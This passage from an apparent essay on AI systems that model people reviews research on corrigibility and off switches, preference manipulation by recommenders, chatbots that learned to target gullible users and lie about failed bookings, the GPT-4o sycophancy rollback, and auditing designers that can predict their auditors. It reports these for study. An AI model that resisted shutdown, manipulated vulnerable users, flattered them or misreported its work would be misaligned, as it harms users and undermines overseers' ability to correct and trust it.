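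Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences and acts on them, even if that means disobeying some orders, can do better than one that follows every order literally. But this advantage depends on the robot's model of the person. If the robot is wrong about how reliable people are, or about which features of the outcome matter to them, it may disobey when the order was right.

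If the machine in the game estimates that the person errs half the time, when they really err 5 per cent of the time, it acts at once and earns 1.0 on average, when deferring would have earned 2.57. Watching the person may not correct this estimate, because either could be wrong when they disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the machine can't determine who is wrong from the person's behaviour alone.

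Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a mistake about possible goals can also remove the incentive to defer, so the machine may ignore the off switch when the person most needs it. ("CIRL" is the original name for assistance games.) Suppose a programming error leaves out every goal under which an action it is considering would be harmful. The machine is then certain that the action is good, so it treats any command to stop as a mistake. Even without complete certainty, the incentive can become very weak. If the machine wrongly puts the probability that the action is good at 95 per cent, it will defer only to someone who errs less than about 7 per cent of the time.

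A defender of the off-switch argument can reply that the machine should always allow that its list of goals may be incomplete. That would preserve some reason to defer, but the designer has to decide how much probability to give to goals nobody has thought of, and too little would have almost no effect. Milli and colleagues favour robots that lean towards obedience and look for signs that their model of the person is wrong. The game supports this, since a robot loses 0.5 by deferring to someone who decides by tossing a coin instead of acting at once, but loses 1.8 by refusing to defer to someone who never errs.

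Carey prefers a shutdown mechanism that relies on fewer assumptions, such as a small component that engineers can check separately from the machine's whole model of human goals. Such a machine would also obey mistaken commands. With a person who errs 40 per cent of the time, obeying would lose only 0.04 on average in this game, but it would lose much more if the person usually chose the worse option, whether through confusion or malice.

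## What if the system changes the people it models?

An off switch protects people less if the machine can change what they want to switch off. People's wants change, sometimes because of the systems they use, but the methods of inference in the earlier sections treat those wants as fixed, so they allow for a machine misreading them but not for it changing them. A system scored on how satisfied people are can raise its score by giving them what they want or by leading them to want something easier to provide.

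### When changing a taste beats serving it

Suppose a video app serves one viewer for two evenings. At first, she would rate a documentary 6 and an outrage clip 2. But watching one clip changes her taste, so from the next evening she would rate a clip 12 and a documentary 1.

Two documentaries give her 6 + 6 = 12 units of satisfaction, and two clips give her 2 + 12 = 14. A system that maximises her total satisfaction would therefore show her the clips, although she would have preferred a documentary on the first evening. The system can do this without any concept of manipulation if, in its training data, people who watched one clip rated later clips highly.

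By her original taste, the two clips are worth 4 and the documentaries 12. By her new taste, the clips are worth 24 and the documentaries 2. We can't determine from these numbers which taste should count. The same numbers could describe piano practice, which is dull on the first evening and absorbing once someone can play a little. Most people would approve of a piano teacher who persisted.

### Which version of the person should count?

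Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. At each step t, the world is in a state s and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which includes anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action a can change both, with probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the designer must decide which state's function to use to score each step. The video app scored each evening by the viewer's taste at the time, so it maximised the sum of R_θₜ over both evenings. Scoring both evenings by her initial taste would mean maximising the sum of R_θ₀ instead.

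Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies them to the viewer, with the added assumption that without the app she would phone a friend each evening. The call is worth 5 by either taste and does not change her taste.

| What the system maximises | What the app does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the person's wants at each moment | Shows two clips | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
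| Satisfaction by their final wants | Shows two clips | Ignores any objection they had beforehand |
| Satisfaction by their initial wants | Shows two documentaries | Can hold people to wants they would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction by the wants they would have had without the system | Shows two documentaries | Gives no credit for helping people develop better wants |
| Satisfaction at each moment, if wants develop as they would have without the system | Shows two documentaries | Forbids teaching and therapy that change what people want |
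| Satisfaction at the next step only | Shows two documentaries | Still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Satisfaction by one set of wants that the designer selects | Depends on the designer | The designer has to decide which wants are right |
| Satisfaction by every set of wants they might have, with none worse off than without the system | Leaves her to phone her friend | Often permits nothing but inaction |

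The last objective is the most cautious. Documentaries would score higher than phone calls by the viewer's original taste, 12 to 10, but lower by the taste for clips, 2 to 10. The app therefore does nothing, even though she would never acquire the taste for clips if it showed her only documentaries.

Sticking to people's initial wants can still give a system reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wants would push him into poetry and keep him there, a loss of 10 units per step by his later judgement.

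Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man initially rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but after one exposure he rates further ones at +100. A system that plans two steps ahead gains nothing by converting him, but one that plans three steps ahead gains 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple settings where a person has two possible sets of wants and can't change back. If average satisfaction is higher after the change, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead. With clickbait, planning less far ahead can be worse. Clickbait wins the next click but loses the user's trust, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not.

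These objectives roughly match methods already in use. Recommenders that maximise engagement over time use the first, scoring each item by the user's state when the user sees it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the second. Raters usually judge a reply after reading it, so a reply that persuades them counts as a good one.

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designer knows exactly what people want and how each action would change those wants, so even a designer with a perfect human model would still have to choose between the eight objectives.

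### Predicting a shift before it happens

Developers can still use a model of how people change to spot a system's unwanted effects in advance. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed testing a recommender on simulated users before releasing it to real ones. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, to estimate users' preferences and how these would change under a different recommender.

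To measure unwanted change, they suggested comparing the predicted preferences with those users would develop if a recommender chose items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalty is the difference in how much the two sets of preferences value the items the user picked. In the video example, with the viewer's unchanged taste as the standard, the second clip is worth 12 by her new taste but 2 by her old one, so the penalty is 10. This reduces the score from 14 to 4, so the documentaries score higher.

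In simulations, a recommender that planned ahead drove users' preferences towards a single point. By the researchers' measure, it did 35 per cent worse than one that looked only one step ahead, which in turn did 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty. The network predicted the shifts almost as well as a method that knew the simulated users' true psychology. With real users, though, its predictions would depend on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and such assumptions are a common point of failure when inferring preferences from behaviour. The penalty would also count against a recommender for welcome changes, such as getting somebody interested in the piano.

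### Singling out the easily influenced

Language models can learn to influence people selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, for example about wanting to take drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see.

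The model had started with safety training, but when all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, it learned to behave badly within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft, and claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

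If a chatbot gives all of 100 users good advice, it pleases 98 of them. If it can recognise the other two and tell them what they want to hear, it pleases all 100. This requires identifying which users are easily influenced, so training on ratings produced a user model that nobody had designed. The danger is the reverse of misspecification, because the model can do more harm the more accurately it identifies vulnerable users. The same information could help a chatbot take extra care with those users, but the ratings rewarded telling them what they wanted to hear. Such results support the argument that modelling people is close to manipulating them.

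Two remedies had mixed success. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often worked better. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather.

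Standard tests also did not detect the problem. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. An evaluator would need to test the model with the kind of users it had learned to exploit. Reading its reasoning would not necessarily help, because when the researchers let it reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

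The evidence comes from simulated users and models with at most 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a few real users give such ratings. They note that paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT and used by hundreds of millions of people. The update made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

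The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

Before release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those users than to the testers and released the update, a decision it later said was wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

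OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates early. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

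The first of these changes deals directly with what went wrong. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction would help if people came to dislike the flattery, as they do with clickbait. It could make matters worse if people came to depend on the flattery, since a system can score better in the long run by changing people's taste, as the video app does. The outcome depends on how people respond, which researchers have since tested.

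### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 leading models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. In one test, they endorsed the user's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

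In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a disapproving chatbot. Compared with those who used the disapproving chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. Some of the gap may come from the other chatbot's disapproval. In a separate experiment, telling people whether a reply came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to how much it swayed them.

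*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people were divided between sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and a group with none. At the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family, though they did not spend less time with other people. These effects are small, but they appeared within three weeks.

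The clearest evidence that a chatbot can change what people want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They steered an open model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

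On a 100-point scale, people at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions increased people's sadness at ending the conversations by 6 points on average, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6. They had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health. Moderate versions had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was closer to the moderate versions than to the extremes.

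Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that can signal dependence but is not a clinical diagnosis. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. This is a serious problem for training on ratings, because ratings from a first conversation overestimate how much people will go on liking such a model, and they later want it partly because they have used it.

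Other evidence is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people a range of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the person's initial leaning. Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted the opposite.

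A more sycophantic version weakened this effect, but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. People also found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that flattery influences decisions, but that the useful information in the advice usually outweighs it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone deciding how to invest can learn from a fact they had overlooked, whereas someone describing a quarrel supplies most of the chatbot's information about it. The comparisons also differ, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with one that disagreed. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore be better than no advice about an investment and still be worse than an honest chatbot about a quarrel. A sycophantic chatbot does not always provide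 useful information, either. In a rule-discovery experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

Experiments like these can't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. A developer who trained on such ratings without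 correction would be rewarding potentially harmful conversations.

### When is influence acceptable?

A developer can't avoid all influence, since people use tutors and therapists, including artificial ones, to change. One possible standard is to judge a change by what the person thought of it beforehand, which would protect the video viewer, who never asked for their tastes to change. In a survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents objected to AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

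However, relying on people's earlier preferences lets what they want at one moment override what they want later. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. When she later asks for fast food, the assistant should probably refuse if she is briefly tempted, but not if she has thought it over and changed her mind. Earlier preferences are also a poor guide to experiences people can't yet judge, such as playing an instrument well.

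Consent is a more flexible standard because people can withdraw it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that people should have meaningful options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, be able to revise their goals, and have a say in governing the systems that shape their choices. These conditions would rule out hiding a failed booking or making it hard to close an account. But the viewer who has acquired a taste for clips may have plenty of options, understand what clips do to her and be free to delete the app, yet stay because she now wants to. The paper notes that a system can make leaving psychologically hard, so consent is convincing only if the system hasn't weakened the person's ability to refuse.

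A third approach relies on what the person would endorse on reflection. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses this as a standard for AI that persuades people. It cites an experiment on article recommendations. When these followed what people said they would ideally like to read, people engaged less but felt their time had been better spent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes reflection measurable by asking whether people support what happened when they look back at a fixed later time.

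But the system may have shaped the person who looks back on it. If the woman's assistant gradually soothes her worries about her health, she may end up eating badly and sincerely approve of how it treated her. Regret is useful evidence when it occurs. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by Claude and later felt that the words weren't their own. A lack of regret is harder to interpret, because the influence may have been good or may have changed how the person judges it. Predicting what someone would think with better information doesn't fully solve this because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it accounts for people learning new facts but not for changes in their values.

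A developer could require that the person approve of the influence both beforehand and afterwards. Piano lessons would usually pass this test. The outrage clips would fail, and so would a therapist's challenge to a patient who resists it at first and is grateful later, unless the patient had agreed in advance to accept such challenges. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that sometimes do too little or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are legitimate, a decision that legal bans on manipulation also require. Where the person's earlier and later views conflict, the earlier one has a practical advantage because a developer can ask for it before the system can influence the answer.

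## Would it be safer for AI systems not to model people?

A chatbot can't single out gullible users if it has no information about who is gullible. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made a broader case for limiting the information AI systems have about people. They were writing about future systems able to do most intellectual work. Most practical plans for making such systems safe involved learning what people want or approve of, but Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on systems that contain as little information about people as possible. They did not consider their arguments decisive.

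### Auditing a designer that can predict the auditor

Suppose an AI system designs a public transport network for a new city. Its developers first test it on data from invented cities, and experts examine the plans and the arguments for them. If everything looks good, the city has to decide whether to build the network.

Kumar and Garrabrant would trust a plan more if the system that produced it had no model of humans, because such a system is unlikely to produce a plan that looks good but isn't. A system that has learned what experts approve of can also win their approval by exploiting their blind spots. The experts can't easily detect this, because they judge each plan by how it looks to them.

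The table gives invented figures for 1,000 plans from each kind of system. It assumes that every good plan looks good and that the experts approve every plan that looks good.

| | Without a human model | With a human model |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 100 | 200 |
| Bad plans that look good | 20 | 300 |
| Bad plans that look bad | 880 | 500 |
| Probability that an approved plan is good | 83% | 40% |

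The last row is g/(g + f), where g is the number of good plans and f is the number of bad plans that look good. In this example, the human model doubles the number of good plans, since information about how people travel ought to help. Approval is still much weaker evidence of quality than it is without the model, and would be at least as strong only if f had risen no higher than 40.

The argument therefore depends on whether a model of humans increases misleading work faster than good work. Kumar and Garrabrant don't measure this, and it probably varies with the task. Experts can check a timetable for missed connections, but they may not notice that a forecast of passenger numbers is too optimistic.

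In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, a human model increases the mutual information between the system's output and the experts' judgement, so the audit is less independent. One remedy is to add a test whose result the system can't predict, though this works only until the system learns how to pass such tests. Suppose the city tries out each approved plan on a single bus line, and the trial exposes nine in ten of the bad ones. The second system would then have 200 good plans and 30 bad ones left, so 87 per cent would be good.

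Removing the human model doesn't make an audit fully independent. If experts reject a strange plan and the developers adjust the system until its plans pass, the result may be a system whose faults the experts miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker than it would be with a human model, because it arises only when the developers revise the system. A system with a human model can take the experts' likely reaction into account in every plan.

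### Bugs, threats and manipulation

Programming errors may also do more harm in a system that has information about people. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's goal. A puzzle-solving system would avoid solving puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy people's wants would try to frustrate those wants, and would have the information to do it well.

Something like this happened on a small scale at OpenAI in 2019. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model on people's ratings when a coding error reversed the reward. They had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it.

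This argument is about the worst outcomes. A system without information about people may do ordinary harm more often, as when a crossing timer gives a slow walker too little time to cross. For a system with little power, this ordinary harm probably matters more than the worst outcomes.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about threats. If a system acts to protect what people value, outsiders can try to control it by threatening those things. For example, a criminal might threaten patients to make a hospital's AI system release confidential records. The same threat would have no effect on a system whose only goal was to prove theorems.

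An AI system with a good psychological model of people can more easily hide a fault or talk somebody into a bad decision. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore describe modelling people as very close to manipulating them, meaning that a system designed to model people is similar to one that manipulates them. The chatbots that learned to target gullible simulated users are evidence for this.

Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, in which case running or deleting it could be wrong. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop internal parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling makes this second problem only slightly more likely.

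### What the approach would give up

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that their approach would be difficult. Developers would have to describe each task precisely, without a system that could work out what they meant. Such descriptions usually leave out something people care about. For example, if developers asked only for short journeys, the transport network might be unusable for anyone in a wheelchair.

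Tasks, even puzzles, also reveal information about people. Systems without human models might be less capable, if imitating human thinking is the best way to do many kinds of work. Even a machine that could prove any theorem would not by itself produce a good future, because people would still have to decide what to use it for.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people either very well or not at all, and should decide which early. This is plausible for systems powerful enough to deceive their auditors, because a mediocre model might be good enough to mislead people but too poor to help them. It is less convincing for simple systems such as the Vienna camera, which has a timer as a fallback and is an improvement despite its very incomplete model of pedestrians.

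### Garrabrant's exchange with Shah

Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in a conversation published in 2021. Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its training feedback. A system could learn physics from people's corrections and still have little information about people, while a system that sells insurance needs a lot, regardless of the source of its feedback.

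Garrabrant replied that many safety plans have people supervise how a system reasons as well as what it concludes. Feedback on the answer to a physics problem can be almost independent of human psychology, but feedback on the reasoning reflects how people think. Shah accepted this point, which he had not appreciated before. He suggested that supervising the reasoning might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten, a figure he said he had made up, but add perhaps 1 per cent in a marketing system.

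If developers don't supervise a system's reasoning, it has to discover how to reason through something like evolution, and may end up with methods that nobody understands. Supervising its reasoning, however, gives the system information that could help it deceive its supervisors. Garrabrant was unsure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to study both.

By then Garrabrant also had a stronger reason for avoiding human models than those in the 2019 essay. Inspectors may one day be able to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people. It is much harder to tell whether a system that reasons about people is helping or manipulating them, because both require a human model. If a system is supposed to have no human model, any sign of one is a warning. Inspectors would need very good tools, however, because a probe that finds no information about people may have been designed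 to detect the wrong thing.

The proposal succeeds only if developers can build powerful scientific systems without human models, those systems are enough to make the world safe, and they carry less risk than the alternatives. Garrabrant thought this combination likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each condition. He guessed that a plan based on human supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to work, partly because learning to reason from people is much easier than starting from nothing.

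Shah also expected any safety advantage to disappear in extremely capable systems. A system that needed more resources to reach its goals would have a reason to learn about the people who controlled those resources, and could do so quickly. Garrabrant agreed that the approach could not last forever and saw it as a way to reach a safer position first.

Shah and Garrabrant disagree mostly because they trust oversight to different degrees. Shah expects it to reduce the risk substantially, while Garrabrant is so pessimistic about every plan that he wants to explore unlikely ones. But both see an advantage in steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. This advice is useful whichever of them is right about oversight.

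### Systems that only do science

Some narrow scientific systems already work without modelling people. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn by filling in missing parts of protein sequences. Such a model has no examples of people's beliefs or choices to learn from, so it could hardly manipulate its users. It can still be dangerous, because someone might use it to help design a harmful virus.

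*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, discusses a more ambitious version called "STEM AI", which would learn only science, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger's main concern is that such narrow systems may not be useful enough to compete. That depends on whether general systems are feasible and whether the economy needs them. The leading systems are now general, which makes it much harder for a developer acting alone to choose narrow ones.

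Restricting an AI system's training data to scientific papers is also a poor way to keep it from learning about people. Scientists write papers to persuade sceptical readers, and many medical papers describe how people behave. Protein sequences and simulated worlds reveal far less about people, but they teach a system much less about science as a whole.

A different proposal is to restrict what a system does with its information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains events and estimates their probability but has no goals to pursue in the world. To explain an election or a bank run, it would need a very good model of humans. Its safety would have to come from its lack of goals and from how people used its answers.

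### Limits on side effects

An agent that acts in the world could instead have a limit on how much it changes. One of the best-known methods is attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019. The agent has a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue the auxiliary goals. In a simplified form,

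penalty(a) = λ · average of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(wait)|.

Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal i after action a, Qᵢ(wait) is how well it could do so after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to cross a storeroom. The short route is worth 6 but pushes a box into a corner, where the robot can't get it out again. The long route is worth 5 and changes nothing.

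| Auxiliary goal | Attainable after waiting | Attainable after the short route |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the middle of the room | 10 | 0 |
| Robot beside the window | 10 | 10 |
| Box against the wall | 8 | 10 |

The differences are 10, 0 and 2, so the average is 4. With λ = 1, the short route is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and the robot takes the long one. It does so without being told that people might need the box. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

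The developer still has to choose λ. With λ below 0.25, the robot would push the box into the corner, whereas a very large λ would stop it from doing anything useful. To know which side effects are worth preventing, the developer needs some idea of what people care about.

The larger problem is that the penalty measures changes in the agent's abilities, and people can suffer without affecting those. If a bill-chasing agent frightens a customer into skipping meals, it may be able to pursue all its auxiliary goals as well as before. The penalty would count the harm if the customer's complaint led the firm to restrict the agent, but the agent would have to predict the complaint to avoid causing the harm in the first place. Kumar and Garrabrant make the related point that limits on side effects make most sense for agents that operate directly in the world, and that such agents will probably need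 to model people anyway.

### Helping people without inferring their goals

An assistant might also help people by preserving or increasing their options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to increase a person's influence over what happens next. They call this influence "effective empowerment" and measure it by the mutual information between the person's action and later states of the world.

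The fork described earlier has a coffee shop on the left and a tea shop on the right. If a barrier diverts everyone to the coffee shop, the way a person turns does not affect where they end up, so the mutual information between turn and destination is 0. If a robot removes the barrier, the turn determines the destination, and the mutual information is 1 bit when the person is equally likely to turn either way. The robot therefore has a reason to clear the path without knowing which drink the person wants.

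In larger settings, neural networks learn to compare how likely a later state is with and without information about the person's current action. The robot's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities. For example, if a right turn raises the probability of reaching the tea shop from 0.5 to 1, the reward is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.

Myers and colleagues used a cooking game to test an assistant that had no explicit model of people. In a cramped kitchen, the assistant and a simulated cook earned 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the cook's goals. The simulated cook had learned by imitation, so the training still relied on a human model. The assistant also had to observe the cook's actions, which may be difficult with real people.

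A theorem connects empowerment with what people want:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

E is the person's effective empowerment, J is the average reward the person earns, β is how reliably they choose well, and e is about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But the proof assumes the person follows the Boltzmann formula, which predicted real players badly in Minecraft. It also assumes that all possible goals are evenly spread and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. The reward is averaged over those goals, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the assistant will help any particular person.

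The measure also gives odd results for decisive people. Someone who always turns left for coffee has an effective empowerment of 0 at the fork, even with both paths open, because an action that never varies carries no information. The robot would gain nothing by keeping this person's path clear. An older definition, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses the greatest influence a person could have, whatever their habits. The open fork is then worth 1 bit to everyone, but the robot also gets credit for opening paths that nobody wants to take.

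More options are not always better. Myers and colleagues note that having a child leaves a family with far fewer holidays to choose from, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one. A developer also has to decide whose options matter when one person's freedom limits another's. The worry about bugs still applies too, because a bug that flipped the sign of the objective would produce a system that takes people's options away.

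Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. Such assistants often write too much code and make decisions the programmer wanted to make. The researchers used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code was, and trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop.

Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, each given the ones before it. The probability of the whole suggestion is 0.95 after one piece, 0.86 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.23 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

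Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained one. Both acceptance rates are low, and the tasks were short programming puzzles.

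Ellis and colleagues' assistant doesn't need to infer what program somebody wants, but its training depends on predicting what they will write next. A predictor of behaviour is the simplest kind of human model. Another language model wrote all the training examples, so the assistant learned what was predictable in a machine's code. Predictability is also a rough guide to which decisions matter. An unimportant variable name may be hard to predict, and a routine command to delete old files may be disastrous despite being easy to predict.

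### Taking people out of the training data

The leading general AI systems learn from large amounts of human writing. To build one that doesn't model people, a developer would have to remove information about people from that text or stop the system from learning it. Experiments since 2025 show that this can work for some subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training set. The filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their general abilities did not suffer, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts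 of words) of further training text.

Removing single words and phrases can be more effective than removing whole documents. Models sometimes learn from fragments, and GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens and left the rest of each document in place. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better in larger models.

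In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering and trained a model to be worse at medical text while it learned everything else. At one billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained only on filtered data did.

Yet restoring removed knowledge can be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of their protein models, then trained the models on the missing sequences. Even for the largest model, with three billion parameters, recovery cost about 80 dollars. They estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filtering would cost less than 100 dollars for someone with suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such data may be hard to obtain, which is plausible for dangerous biology. But data about people is widely available, and a chatbot's developer collects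 more of it every day.

None of these four studies tried to remove knowledge of people, which would probably be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Almost everything people write contains information about what they believe and want. Even a mathematics textbook reveals which mistakes its author expected readers to make. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 2 began to do better than chance on false-belief tasks after seeing 12.5 per cent of its training data. The ability came from general training on text, although it remained unreliable on harder versions of the tasks.

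A chatbot trained on filtered data would also learn about people while it was being used. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A conversation similarly contains a lot of information about the user. Later training on people's ratings would teach the chatbot more, as would any long task that depended on people's reactions. An agent with only immediate goals might need to know much less about people, though.

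Filtering is better suited to removing specific kinds of information about people. The language models that treated well-known users differently, for example, must have learned about those users from particular documents. A developer could remove those documents, along with manuals on high-pressure selling or ways to exploit lonely people. A chatbot trained without them would still model people, but it would have to work out more of these techniques for itself.

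## What must developers and public authorities know about the people affected?

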